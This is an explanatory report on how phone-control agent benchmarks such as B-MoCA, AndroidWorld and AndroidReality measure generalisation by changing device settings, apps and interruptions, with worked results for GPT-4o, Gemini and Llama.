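# How phone-control benchmarks measure generalisation by varying the device, the interface and the app

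## What does a phone-control benchmark test, and what would it mean to generalise?

A phone-control agent is a program that carries out instructions by operating a phone through its screen. It is built on a language model or a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. It taps, swipes and types much as a person does, so it can in principle use any app that a person can. Developers hope such agents will take over routine chores and help people who find phones hard to operate, including people with physical disabilities.

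A phone-control benchmark consists of a set of tasks, at least one phone to attempt them on, and a rule for deciding whether an attempt succeeded. The main result is the success rate, the percentage of attempts that satisfy the rule. Success rates have risen fast. The best agent tested in *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) completed 30.6% of the tasks, while people completed 80%. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) cites systems that exceed 90% on live Android benchmarks. But most such benchmarks tie each task to a single app on a phone with a single set-up, whereas people's phones differ in layout, text size, language and choice of apps. An agent generalises to the extent that it still succeeds across those differences.

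### One task, from instruction to verdict

*B-MoCA* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2024) defines 131 tasks for Android phones, such as "create alarm at 10:30 am". The phone is an emulator, software that reproduces a working Android phone on a computer. Each attempt begins from a snapshot, a saved image of a phone with its settings and apps in place, so every agent can start from the same screen.

The agent's program sends the language model a prompt containing the instruction, the available actions, up to four previous actions and an account of the current screen. The model replies with a description of the screen, a reason for its next step, and one action, such as "tap(5)", which taps the element numbered 5. A converter turns this text into a touch at the right point, and the emulator responds as a phone would. About three seconds later, the program collects the new screen and prompts the model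 again. To set the alarm, a successful agent typically opens the clock app, goes to the alarm page, adds an alarm, sets the hour and minutes, and confirms.

Meanwhile, a piece of code called a success detector inspects the phone's state to check whether the task is done. For this task, it searches Android's system log for an entry that gives the next alarm time as 10:30:00. The attempt ends in success when the entry appears, or in failure if the agent uses up its 11 permitted steps first. A reply in the wrong format leaves the phone unchanged but still counts as a step.

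Success detectors can also use other evidence. When the task is to set an alarm "on every weekday", the detector reads the clock app's own database and checks the hour, the minutes and a code for the days. For a calculator task, it reads the formula on the screen. Where they can, Rawles and colleagues check stored data, such as the database of sent messages, because it changes less than a screen's appearance. All these detectors check only the outcome, however it was reached. Somebody must therefore be able to express that outcome in code, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that tasks with ambiguous success criteria remain hard to evaluate this way.

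The step limit also affects what the success rate measures. Rawles and colleagues typically allow twice the number of steps that a person needs. In B-MoCA, an agent that would have set the alarm on its twelfth step fails because it runs out of steps, and it gets the same score as an agent that never found the clock. This matters when the phone's setup changes, because a missing home-screen icon adds steps even for an agent that searches sensibly.

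Agents receive the screen as a screenshot, a screen description, or both. A screen description is a text list of the on-screen elements, which Android supplies in versions called the view hierarchy and the accessibility tree. In B-MoCA, each entry gives a number, the type of element, any text or label, and details such as whether a box is ticked. An agent that reads only this list cannot see the wallpaper. If it taps by number, the converter works out the position, so the agent can still hit a button that has moved a little. An agent that works from screenshots alone has to find the button in the image and supply the coordinates itself. A change to the phone that is harmless to one agent can therefore cause serious problems for another.

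Neither form of input has been reliably better. In *AndroidWorld*, adding labelled screenshots to the screen description lowered the agent's score from 30.6% to 25.4% with GPT-4 Turbo but raised it from 19.4% to 22.8% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Many later agents depend on images. *AndroidReality* (Liu, Da and colleagues, 2026) evaluated eight open-source agents, all of which worked from the latest screenshot and a history of their own actions.

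### Why live emulators replaced recordings

Earlier tests mostly used recorded demonstrations. A person carries out a task while software saves each screen and action. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) describes how the evaluation then goes through the recording step by step. At each step, the model receives the recorded screen and history up to that point, proposes an action, and earns credit if the action matches the person's. The model then receives the next recorded screen, whatever action it proposed.

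This is easy to run and repeat, but a step usually has more than one valid action. *MobiBench* (2025) reports an average of 2.95 valid actions per step in mobile tasks, and a recording with one correct answer marks the others wrong. *GUI-Libra* (2026) gives a constructed example in which the score rises while the model gets worse. Suppose a model chooses the demonstrated action with probability 0.2 and a different valid action with probability 0.7. Its real chance of a valid step is 0.9, but its score against the recording is 0.2. Further training shifts the probabilities to 0.4 and 0.1, which doubles the score but lowers the real chance of a valid step to 0.5.

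Models can do better or worse in live tests than in offline tests on recordings. The model in *UItron* (2025) did consistently better on live Chinese apps than offline, where a single wrong step failed the whole task, because on a live phone it could notice a mistake and recover. Lee and colleagues saw the reverse with a version of Meta's Llama-3 that they had trained on human demonstrations. It predicted the actions in those demonstrations accurately but had limited success on live emulators because it could not recover from its own errors. Part of that gap may come from testing the model on recordings it was trained on. Even so, no constant correction would turn a recording score into a live one, and Rawles and colleagues call live evaluation of outcomes the "gold standard".

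Live tests need separate checking code for every task, and *MobiBench* warns that their results can be difficult to reproduce across agents or over time. Logins and changing content make some apps especially hard to test live. For those apps, *ElderBench* (2026), a benchmark of phone tasks for older adults, uses recordings instead. It merges several demonstrations of each task into a graph of screens, so that an agent can follow any of the recorded routes.

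*AndroidWorld* makes its tests repeatable by keeping the phone set-up the same. Its main set-up is an emulated Pixel 6 running Android 13, with fixed app versions and no logins, and the software resets the date to 15 October 2023 before every task. This makes different agents' scores comparable, but the scores describe only one environment, meaning a particular combination of device, settings, installed apps, layout and stored data. The team also tested its agent on one other phone, a Pixel 5 with Android 12, where it scored 28.4%. That still leaves most of the possible differences untested.

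### Five kinds of novelty

"New" can refer to quite different things in this field, and an agent may cope with one kind of novelty and fail at another.

| Kind of novelty | What changes | Example with the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| New task instance | The details in the instruction | 6:45 am instead of 10:30 am |
| New task template | The kind of request | Delete an alarm instead of creating one |
| New device setting | The phone's layout, text size, language or similar | The same alarm on a phone set to Korean |
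| New app | The app that does the job | The same alarm in another company's clock app |
| Unexpected interruption | An event in the middle of the attempt | A permission request covers the clock |

A task template is an instruction with blanks for details such as a name or a time, and a task instance is the template with the blanks filled in. *AndroidWorld* fills the blanks in its 116 templates at random. Even this small variation affected the agent that Rawles and colleagues built, which seemed incapable of some tasks with one set of details but solved them fairly often with others.

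Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Online Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Agents*, divided *AndroidWorld* into training and test sets that do not overlap. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. The training improved its performance by 26.1% on unseen instances, 15.7% on unseen templates and 8.3% on unseen apps. The gains shrink as the test moves further from the training, as one would expect, but the three test sets contain different tasks, so other differences between those tasks may also affect the figures.

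Tran and colleagues also define a new app differently from the table. Under the table's definition, an agent might train on calendar tasks and be tested on camera tasks, so the app, the template and the instance are all new. Tran and colleagues change only the app. In their benchmark, an agent told to set an alarm for 6:00 pm succeeds if an enabled alarm exists at that time, regardless of which clock app holds it or how that app stores it. Keeping the task fixed isolates the effect of the app, whereas a failure in the camera test could come from either an unfamiliar task or an unfamiliar screen.

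Liu and colleagues distinguish changes in how the screen looks, such as text size, colour theme and orientation, from interruptions during an attempt, such as pop-ups, permission requests and notifications. They put taps that the phone delays or drops in another category. An agent has to work with larger text throughout an attempt, but when a pop-up appears, it has to deal with the interruption and then return to its task.

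The rest of this report mainly covers changes to device settings and apps. When either changes, the user still asks for the same thing and wants the same result, so success rates can be compared directly. The generalisation gap is the success rate in a reference environment minus the rate in the changed one, in percentage points. An agent whose success rate falls from 70% to 55% has a gap of 15 points. The gap should be reported with the success rates, because an agent that fails everywhere has a gap of zero.

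### Randomising to train and randomising to test

The idea of deliberately varying the surroundings came to phone control from robotics, where it began as a training method. Robots learn quickly and safely in simulation, but a simulated room never quite matches a real one. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, varied their simulation instead of making it realistic. They trained a neural network to locate objects on a simulated table while randomising the objects' positions, the lighting, the camera angle, the clutter and the surface textures, many of which were patterns no real table would have. They reasoned that, with enough variety, the real world might appear to the network as "just another variation".

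It largely worked. On 480 webcam images of real objects, the network's error averaged about 1.5 cm with no training on real images, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. Tobin and colleagues credit earlier researchers with related ideas, including a pair who trained a drone in varied simulated scenes and then flew it in real corridors. The technique, called domain randomisation, still requires some knowledge of the target. In practice, according to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), engineers first calibrate the simulator against the physical system so that the random variations cover real conditions.

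The other half of the idea, using variety as a test, came from video games. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced 16 games in which a program generates each level. Its standard test of generalisation trains an agent on 500 levels and measures it on levels drawn from the full range. Agents overfitted badly, learning the particular levels rather than the game, and needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between training and test performance. In another experiment, agents trained on one fixed sequence of levels became competent at the first several, which gave "an illusion of meaningful progress", but almost nothing they learned carried over to levels in random order. A benchmark with one fixed phone can create the same illusion if developers keep adjusting their agents to it.

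Generating levels at random tests an agent under a wide range of conditions, but when the agent fails, the cause may be hard to identify. Gu and colleagues contrast this approach with controllable variation, in which the tester chooses which features to change and sets their values. Controllable variation suits phones well because anyone can change the text size or the language separately.

*AndroidEnv* (Toyama, Hamel and colleagues, 2021) introduced a platform for experiments that connected learning agents to the Android emulator through screen images and touches. Users could choose the virtual device and define their own tasks, such as setting an alarm in the clock app. The paper described its first tasks as a starting point and not a definitive benchmark. Lee and colleagues built the benchmark B-MoCA on top of AndroidEnv, with 35 environments for training and 10 for testing. B-MoCA first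 appeared in 2024, and Lee, Min and colleagues (2026) published it in conference proceedings as *Benchmarking Mobile Device Control Agents across Diverse Configurations*.

B-MoCA uses variety for both training and testing. Some of its agents learn from human demonstrations across the 35 training environments, which is domain randomisation as Tobin and colleagues practised it, and are then tested in the test environments. The off-the-shelf language models get no such training. For them, the training environments supply at most a few worked examples for the prompt, and the changes of layout and language serve only as a test. Lee and colleagues know which phone set-ups their own agents trained on, so they can tell which ones are unseen. They cannot know this for a commercial model, even in a "zero-shot" test, because that label usually means only that the prompt contains no worked examples.

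## How can the environment change while the task stays the same?

To measure a generalisation gap, the tester has to change the phone while keeping the user's request and the standard for success the same. Benchmark developers make these changes in four places.

| Where the change happens | What can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The saved image of the phone | Device, icon layout, text size, language | Instruction and success detector |
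| The details of the task | Names, dates, amounts | Device and its settings |
| A layer between agent and phone | What the agent sees, what follows an action, whether an action takes effect | Task and success detector |
| The apps | Theme, stored data, or the whole app | The kind of request and the intended outcome |

### Saving phones with different settings

B-MoCA's changes all happen before an attempt begins. An installation script in its code repository creates the virtual phones, arranges the icons, sets the wallpaper and theme, and saves a snapshot of each set-up. This takes about an hour. The software later loads one snapshot at random for training or testing. Other researchers can define new environments by editing the configuration files.

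Lee and colleagues vary six features: the device, the display density, the positions of icons on the home screen, the wallpaper, dark mode and the locale, which sets the phone's language and region. Display density, measured in dots per inch (DPI), determines how large text, icons and controls appear. The emulated Pixel 3 runs at 330, 440 or 550 DPI. A button 99 pixels wide at the lowest setting is 165 pixels wide at the highest, so fewer items fit on the screen, and an agent may have to scroll to reach one that was visible at a lower setting.

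All 35 training environments emulate a Pixel 3. The 10 test environments also include a Pixel 4, a Pixel 4 XL, a Pixel 6 and a tablet. The training environments cover 12 locales, and the test environments add three more. At least 21 of the training environments are in US English, so the other 11 locales share at most 14. An agent trained on this set therefore sees many home-screen layouts but only one phone model, and few examples of any language except English. A Pixel 3 in English with a rearranged home screen and a tablet in an unfamiliar language both count as unseen environments, but the tablet is a much harder test for such an agent.

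The first version of B-MoCA had 60 tasks, and the current one has 131. The simplest, such as "open the camera app", allow four steps. The longest allows 19 and requires the agent to turn off the featured article in the Wikipedia app, enlarge the text to 180% and return to the main feed. Each task has the same instruction, step limit and success detector in every environment.

The agent's controls have to stay the same too. Lee and colleagues express touch positions relative to the size of the screen, so one command can work on both a small phone and a tablet. They also checked that the back, home and overview commands hit the right buttons on every device. Without that check, a fault in the converter that turns the agent's commands into touches could make the agent fail on the tablet.

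A snapshot can reproduce almost any arrangement a user could set up by hand. But it only fixes the starting point, so delivering a message halfway through a task requires another method.

### Filling the same template with new details

AndroidWorld varies the task's content. One of its templates reads "Send a text message to {phone_number} with message: {message}". Before an attempt, the software randomly picks a phone number and a message, writes them into the instruction and prepares the phone to match. A number called the random seed determines these choices, so the same seed always produces the same details. After the attempt, the success detector searches the phone's message database for that number and text. Rawles and colleagues note that the hard part is writing a check that remains valid for every possible set of details.

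The phone stays the same. New task details can change what the agent has to do on the screen: a longer list may require scrolling, and a longer message requires more typing. But no seed will produce larger text, a Korean menu or a different home screen. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) therefore class AndroidWorld as varying only the task instance, not the visual theme or the data that the apps hold at the start.

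Content alone can change the score by several points. The best agent that Rawles and colleagues built scored 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2% with three different seeds, and its 28.4% on the older Pixel 5 lies inside that range. Comparisons between phones therefore need the same seeds on both, because a harder draw of names and dates could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of the phone. Some noise remains even with matched seeds, since the agent's results also varied when Rawles and colleagues repeated a task with identical details.

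### Placing a layer between the agent and the phone

AndroidReality keeps AndroidWorld's 116 tasks and their success detectors but inserts a layer of software between the agent and the emulator. Liu and colleagues describe this setup as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. It consists of the phone's states, the actions available to the agent, a transition rule that gives the next state after each action, a reward for completing the task, and a discount factor that sets how much later rewards count. The layer can alter the agent's observations, the transitions or the actions. The reward stays the same, so success is judged as it was on the unaltered phone.

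Suppose that an agent taps "Save". Normally the tap reaches the phone, the phone saves the file, and the agent receives the new screen. The layer can interfere at three points:

- **The action.** It can delay the tap or discard it.
- **The transition.** The tap arrives, but a permission request appears where the agent expected the saved file.
- **The observation.** The file is there, but the screen comes back in landscape format or with larger text. Liu and colleagues call these state-level changes.

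Of the 24 alterations, eight change the observation, six change actions and ten change transitions. Each has adjustable settings. By default, the large-text alteration multiplies the text size by 1.35, another drops each action with a probability of 0.08, and a third delays each action by 1.5 seconds with a probability of 0.15. Changes to the display last for the whole attempt, whereas a pop-up appears at a chosen step.

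The formal scheme treats larger text as a change in what the agent observes, but the phone itself has to change as well. If the layer only redrew the image the agent sees, a tap on the enlarged button could miss the real one. The text-size settings include a pause for the screen to settle and an option to restore the old size afterwards, which suggests the layer changes Android's own display settings.

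Liu and colleagues pair each task with one alteration, use the same pairings for every agent, and run each agent on every task with and without the alteration. All eight agents completed fewer tasks with the alterations. Because both runs use the same tasks, differences in task difficulty cannot explain the gap. Comparisons between alterations are weaker, because each of the 24 alterations is applied to a different set of tasks, averaging about five of the 116. If agents lose more points under rotation than under dark mode, the rotated tasks may have been more sensitive to any change.

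The step limit lets an agent take 20 times as many steps as a person needs, compared with about twice as many in AndroidWorld's own tests. That leaves room to close a pop-up or repeat a tap that didn't register. Liu and colleagues count the extra steps separately, which helps distinguish an agent that copes slowly from one that doesn't cope at all.

### Changing the apps

Researchers who control an app's source code can change the app directly. In *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) edited the code of Android apps and then installed either the original or the altered version on an emulator. The seven changes on phones include larger text, a flipped screen, an overlay and an incoming call. The team checked by hand that each altered app still worked, because a change that broke a necessary button would make the task impossible.

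D'Oro and colleagues built 15 Android apps for their benchmark, DigiWorld, covering activities such as banking, shopping and messaging. Each app stores its data, starting screen and theme separately, so the tester can change one without changing the others. An agent might have to send the same payment in light or dark mode, from the home screen or the settings page, with three contacts or fifty. OpenApps also varies the appearance of purpose-built apps, while Tran and colleagues replace the whole app.

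Purpose-built apps give testers much more control, but a good result in an imitation banking app is only indirect evidence of how well an agent would do in a real one. AndroidWorld instead uses unmodified apps, so its scores measure performance on software that people install, but testers can vary only what Android and those apps allow.

D'Oro and colleagues also showed that a high score in a fixed environment can come from knowing the right taps in advance. They recorded successful sequences of actions by a leading model and wrote a script that repeated them without any input from the screen. On 96 tasks from MobileWorld, a benchmark where each task always starts from the same state, the script succeeded 41.5% of the time and the model 32.7%. The script did better because it could repeat a single lucky success. On DigiWorld, where the data, theme and starting screen changed between attempts,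 the script scored 6.9% and the model 45.7%.

### Keeping the standard for success the same

Changing the environment is useful only if the success detector still works afterwards. In B-MoCA's 10:30 alarm task, for example, the detector relies on a system-log entry that Android produces regardless of the clock icon's position or the text size.

For the weekday version, the check reads the clock app's database, where the code for the days has to be 31. The app gives each day a value, starting with 1 for Monday and doubling each day, so Monday to Friday add up to 31 (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16). The code is the same whether the buttons on the screen are in English or Korean. However, the check only works with Google's clock app, because an alarm set in a different app wouldn't change that database.

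Detectors that read the screen need more care. Many of B-MoCA's detectors find an element by its internal identifier, which users never see and which should not change with the layout or language. But one task in the photo editor Snapseed counts as complete when the selected filter has the label "Portrait". If the app translates that label on a phone set to Korean, the detector will record a failure even though the agent chose the right filter, and the error would look like poor generalisation.

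A detector can also be too lenient. For "turn on alarm at 9 am", B-MoCA's detector looks for a log entry for a new alarm instance, but its search pattern does not include the time. On a phone with several alarms, an agent could therefore switch on the wrong one and pass. This may be harmless if every snapshot contains the same stored alarms.

Changing the stored data can also change the correct answer. The most recent transaction, for example, differs from one bank account to another. DigiWorld's software therefore works out the expected answer from whichever set of data it has loaded. Before any agent runs, it also discards combinations of task and data where the task is impossible, such as a transfer larger than the account balance, or where the success detector already passes on the untouched phone. Without these checks, some environments would contain impossible tasks and others would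 contain tasks that pass without any action, so the difference in scores between environments would be a poor measure of the agent.

### Choosing which combinations to test

The tester still has to decide which settings to combine. In experimental design, each feature that varies is a factor, and each of its settings is a level. For example, a test might vary five factors (device, display density, language, wallpaper and icon layout), with three levels each.

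The smallest design starts from a reference phone and changes one factor at a time. With two alternatives for each of the five factors, it needs 11 environments, including the reference. Lee and colleagues used a small version of this design, with five variants of a standard test environment. One variant moved the icons, two changed the display density (one smaller, one larger), and two changed the language (one to French, one to Korean). *VenusBench-Mobile* (2026) applies four separate changes to the same tasks: a Chinese translation, a reworded instruction, a dark theme and a tablet layout. If the success rate falls in one of these variants by more than chance would explain, the tester knows which change was responsible.

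This design cannot detect interactions, where two changes together have a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose that moving an icon off the home screen lowers an agent's score by 10 points, because the agent must search the full list of apps, and that larger text lowers it by 5. On a phone with both changes, the larger text also makes the list longer to scroll through, so the agent could run out of steps and lose 30 points rather than 15.

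Changing several factors together can expose such a loss and is closer to real life, since people's phones usually differ in more than one way. One of B-MoCA's test environments has fewer icons on the home screen, larger icons and Korean text. An agent's failure there is evidence of how it performs on that phone, but readers can't tell from the score alone how much each change contributed.

A full factorial design tests every combination, so it can measure each factor's effect and all the interactions. Five factors at three levels each make 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 environments. Running B-MoCA's 131 tasks once in each would take 31,833 attempts. At ten steps per attempt and three seconds' wait per step, the waiting alone would take one emulator about 11 days. B-MoCA's actual options of five devices, three sizes, 13 wallpapers, 15 locales and light or dark mode make 5,850 combinations, without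 counting changes in icon position. Its 45 environments are less than 1% of that number.

A compromise is to test a balanced selection of environments. In a fractional factorial design, 27 of the 243 environments are enough for every pair of levels from two different factors to appear equally often. The tester can then estimate each factor's average effect if interactions between factors are small. B-MoCA's environments are not balanced this way, because every training environment uses the same phone.

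D'Oro and colleagues sample configurations at random from DigiWorld, which has more than 8,000 valid ones per task template and over 3.2 million in total. Each model made 20 attempts per template, or 7,740 overall. To isolate the effect of the theme, they compare pairs of configurations that have different themes but the same task details, stored data and starting screen. They do the same for the other three factors. Each comparison changes one factor, as in the design that needs the fewest attempts, but the other settings vary from pair to pair instead of matching a single reference phone. Random sampling also lets them estimate the average success rate across the whole range. However, few attempts fall on any one combination, so an especially bad pairing of settings can go unnoticed.

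## What happened when B-MoCA moved icons and changed size and language?

Lee and colleagues ran two experiments on how prompted language models perform on different phones. The main one measured how far success rates fell when three models attempted all 131 tasks on three phones that differed in several ways at once. A follow-up helps explain the drop by testing one of the models on phones that each differed from a reference phone in a single feature.

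The scores come from 2024 models, which much stronger ones have since replaced. Newer agents still face the same obstacles. If the home screen has no Wikipedia icon, for example, an agent that needs Wikipedia has to look for it elsewhere.

### The same tasks on three phones

The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3 70B, the larger of the two Llama 3 models that Lee and colleagues used. All three worked zero-shot from the screen description alone, without screenshots. Each model attempted every task three times in each of three test environments, for a total of 1,179 attempts.

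| | Environment 100 | Environment 101 | Environment 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home screen | Icons for all the apps needed | Icons rearranged, some apps missing | Fewer icons |
| Text and icon size | Standard | Changed | Larger |
| Language | English | English | Korean |
| Wallpaper | Standard | Standard | Changed |
| GPT-4o success rate | 55.7% | 48.9% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro success rate | 39.7% | 31.3% | 25.5% |
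| Llama 3 70B success rate | 36.9% | 19.3% | 16.8% |

Every model did best in environment 100 and worst in environment 105. The generalisation gap between the two was about 13 points for GPT-4o, 14 for Gemini and 20 for Llama, each several times the standard errors that Lee and colleagues report. GPT-4o completed an average of 73 tasks in environment 100 and 56 in environment 105.

The choice of phone also affects how the models compare. In environment 100, Gemini is less than three points ahead of Llama, so a benchmark that used only that phone would make the two look about equally good. In environment 101, Gemini is 12 points ahead. Llama's score fell 17.6 points from environment 100 to environment 101 and about 2.5 more in environment 105, while GPT-4o's and Gemini's scores fell six to eight points at each step.

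Most of the failures did not result from an unusual set-up. GPT-4o failed about 58 tasks even in environment 100, more than three times the 17 it lost by moving to environment 105. Lee and colleagues describe two common errors among the prompted models. Agents often treated a task as finished too early, for example after entering "cos(18)" instead of "cos(180)". They also made mistakes in long sequences of actions, such as dialling a phone number digit by digit. In zero-shot tests, GPT-4o never successfully called the White House, whose number has ten digits.

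These failures also keep the gap small, because a task that an agent fails on every phone adds nothing to it. B-MoCA has 13 tasks that involve dialling a number. If an agent can't dial reliably on any phone, those tasks shrink the gap even if the agent copes badly with new layouts.

### Several changes at once

Not every fall in the table can be assigned to a single cause. GPT-4o lost about six points between environments 101 and 105. The most obvious difference is the Korean text in 105, but Lee and colleagues attribute the extra errors there to fewer icons and larger icons as well, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the three changes.

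The earlier step has the same problem on a smaller scale, because environment 101 changes both the icons and the size. Some of Llama's 17.6-point loss could come from the size setting, although Llama's behaviour when an app was missing, described below, suggests the icons were the main cause.

The wallpaper cannot have caused any of the losses in environment 105, because these agents could not see it. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about how a busy photograph behind the icons would affect an agent that works from screenshots. Lee and colleagues also do not list a change of device among the differences between the three environments, so the scores do not show how these models would do on a tablet.

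### One change at a time

For the follow-up, Lee and colleagues ran GPT-4o zero-shot on all the tasks in the five variants that each differ from their standard environment (environment 100) in one way.

| Feature changed | Result for GPT-4o | What changes for an agent that reads text |
|---|---|---|
| Icon location | The most harmful change | The app it needs may not be on the home screen |
| Larger display density | More harmful than the smaller setting | Fewer items fit on the screen, and some controls change shape |
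| Smaller display density | Less harmful than the larger setting | More items fit on the screen |
| Korean | Relatively little effect | Labels and the order of the app list change |
| French | Less effect than Korean | Labels and the order of the app list change |

The follow-up covers only GPT-4o, and none of the five variants changes only the wallpaper, the colour theme or the device.

The ranking also depends on which settings the researchers chose, because there is no common scale for comparing a rearranged home screen with a 25% increase in display density. Hiding one rarely used app would presumably have little effect on the results, while hiding a few that many tasks use could have a large one. Of B-MoCA's 131 tasks, 25 use the clock, 19 the calculator and 16 Wikipedia. Those three apps account for 46% of the tasks, so the effect of "icon location" depends heavily on whether their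 icons remain on the home screen.

### Why a missing icon does so much damage

The name "icon location" is slightly misleading. An agent that taps by number has little trouble when an icon moves from one corner of the home screen to another, but it has more trouble when the icon isn't on the home screen.

In environment 100, opening Wikipedia from the home screen takes a single tap. If the icon is missing, the agent has to swipe up to open the full list of apps, find Wikipedia, perhaps by scrolling, and then tap it. The app list also gives the agent more to read. In a demonstration that Lee and colleagues include in a prompt, the description of the home screen has 39 numbered elements. After the demonstrator swipes up, the description has 84 elements, and the demonstrator taps number 74.

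GPT-4o sometimes didn't search for an app that was missing from the home screen. In environment 101, where Wikipedia was missing, it tapped the Walmart icon instead. The standard prompt explains that swiping up can open the app list from the home screen, so a lack of instructions can't explain the mistake. The model may have chosen the best match among the elements on screen without accounting for the possibility that none of them was right.

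The models differed in how often they made this kind of mistake. On six of the harder tasks, Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4o often responded to a missing icon by swiping across the home screen or exploring the app list, while Llama tended to tap an irrelevant app that was visible. GPT-4o also described the screen in more detail, often with an exact list of the icons, which may have helped it notice that the one it needed wasn't there.

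This fits Llama's results in the main experiment. Llama lost most of its points in environment 101, the first with some icons missing. It may already have failed most of the tasks that required a search by that point, which would leave it fewer points to lose in environment 105.

A missing icon can also affect almost any task, because nearly all of them begin with opening an app. 18 tasks require only opening the app. In the others, an agent that can't find the app will fail even if it could do the rest of the task, such as setting an alarm once the clock is open.

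### Why larger text can change the task itself

A higher display density can force an agent to scroll. It can also make Android and its apps rearrange a page or use a different version of a control when space is short.

The clearest example is the clock app, where the user sets an alarm's hour and minutes on a control that is circular in environment 100 and rectangular in environment 105. Lee and colleagues note that display density affects the shape of such controls and how an agent has to operate them. The agent therefore needs a different sequence of actions in each environment to follow the same instruction and set the same alarm.

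That change alone could noticeably affect the overall score. Seventeen of the 131 tasks involve setting the time of a new alarm. If an agent completed all 17 with one version of the control and none with the other, its success rate would fall by 13 percentage points. GPT-4o's loss must have been smaller, since it didn't complete all of those tasks to begin with. In zero-shot tests across B-MoCA's test environments, it succeeded in 87% of attempts to create a simple alarm and 33% for one that repeats every weekday.

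A smaller setting puts more items on the screen, which gives the agent a longer description to read but should rarely hide what it is looking for. This may be why GPT-4o had less difficulty with small text than with large. The difficulty with large text would most affect people who can't use their phones without it.

### Why French and Korean did less harm

When the phone's language changes, the instructions stay in English, so an agent told to open the clock has to recognise the app under its French or Korean name. Android also reorders the app list, which it sorts alphabetically in the phone's language. On a French phone, for example, the clock app is called "Horloge" and moves from the Cs to the Hs.

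GPT-4o performed fairly well in both languages, particularly French. Its ability in these languages may partly explain this, but the screen description may also have helped. For each element, Lee and colleagues gave the model the visible label and any internal identifier the app's developers had assigned. These identifiers are usually in English whatever the phone's language. In the Wikipedia app, for instance, the search tab's identifier ends in "nav_tab_search". An agent on a Korean phone could therefore choose the right tab without reading Korean, if the tab had an identifier. An agent that works only from screenshots would not have these identifiers, so the language result may not apply to it.

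The one-factor test was also a mild test of language because the French and Korean variants kept the home screen of environment 100, which had an icon for every app the agent needed. The agent had to recognise a translated name among a few dozen elements, but it rarely had to search the reordered app list. Environment 105 had Korean text and lacked some of the icons, so an agent might have to find an app by its Korean name in a long, partly hidden list. GPT-4o's good result with Korean alone therefore doesn't show that Korean added little to the difficulty of environment 105.

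Changing the language can also cause technical faults, and Lee and colleagues guarded against one of them. In Instagram, they lengthened the wait between steps to as much as 30 seconds, because the app has more to load after a change of locale. With the usual wait, an agent might receive a half-loaded screen and fail for a reason unrelated to how well it understands the language. The photo-editing task whose success detector looks for the English word "Portrait" may still be faulty. It is one of 131 tasks, so it could add at most 0.8 points to the gap.

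Other tests from the period are less useful for isolating the effect of language. In *SPA-Bench* (2024), agents generally did better on English tasks than on Chinese ones, but the two sets of tasks used different apps. *SPA-Bench* attributes the gap to both the models' weaker Chinese and the greater complexity of the Chinese apps, and its results can't separate the two effects. B-MoCA's French and Korean variants use the same apps and instructions as the English phone, so they are a fairer test of language, though a small one.

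### Why screenshots did not help

An agent that struggles with an unfamiliar phone might be expected to do better if it can see the screen as well as read a description of it. Lee and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o and Gemini on six of the harder tasks, across B-MoCA's test environments. The screenshots made little difference or lowered the success rate. These are GPT-4o's zero-shot results:

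| Task | Screen description only | Screen description and screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| Create an alarm for 10:30 am | 87% | 80% |
| Create the same alarm for every weekday | 33% | 23% |
| Open the "add a language" page | 77% | 53% |
| Enter "cos(180)" in the calculator | 17% | 13% |
| Call the White House | 0% | 0% |
| Turn off three topics in Wikipedia's feed | 30% | 27% |
| Average | 41% | 33% |

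Scores did not improve on any task, and the largest fall, 24 points, was on a task that mostly involves finding the right page in the phone's settings. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised both averages, but the version with screenshots was still ten points behind the version without them.

Lee and colleagues suggest two explanations. Phone screens may have differed too much from the images the models had trained on. The image also made the input longer, which may have made it harder for the models to use the rest of it. They did not test either explanation separately.

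The low resolution of the images may also have been to blame. The software shrank every screenshot to 256 by 512 pixels before sending it to the model, which is about one-eighteenth of the pixels on a Pixel 3's 1,080 by 2,160 screen. Text 40 pixels high would shrink to between nine and ten pixels. Small labels would have been hard to read, and the model already had their text in the screen description. The experiment therefore shows that small, low-resolution screenshots added nothing useful to a detailed text list, but it didn't test the same models with full-size images.

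The published averages don't show whether wallpaper affected the agents that used screenshots. Those agents could see the different backgrounds, but the averages combine results from phones that also differed in layout, size, language and device.

Other results from the time also suggest that agents relied mainly on the text. In *MobileAgentBench* (2024), an agent built on GPT-3.5, which could read only text, completed more tasks than some agents built on the newer GPT-4V, which could also use images. The agents also differed in design, so this comparison is loose. *OpenApps* (2025) makes a more direct comparison using a single model. On one set of tasks, GPT-4o succeeded every time with a screenshot and the accessibility tree, but only 11% of the time with the screenshot alone.

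## Do newer agents cope with tablets, large text and rotated screens?

The models in B-MoCA's main experiment received a text list of what was on the screen. Many newer agents work from screenshots alone, so a tablet, a rotated screen or a different text size can cause them more trouble by moving the buttons they have to find.

Three benchmarks from 2026 tested newer agents under changes to the device, screen orientation or display settings. Most agents completed fewer tasks, with losses ranging from almost nothing to more than half of an agent's successes. The evidence is fairly good for landscape tablets, weaker for rotated phones and smaller display settings, and weakest for large text.

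### Twenty tasks in five settings

*VenusBench-Mobile* extends AndroidWorld's software and includes a test of whether agents can do the same task under different conditions. Each agent attempts each of 20 tasks in its original form, with Chinese instructions, with reworded instructions, in a dark theme and on a 2,560 × 1,600 landscape tablet, for a total of 100 task versions.

Unlike B-MoCA's language test, which changes the language of the interface, the Chinese variant changes only the language of the instruction. It therefore tests whether an agent understands a Chinese request, but not whether it can use a phone with a Chinese interface.

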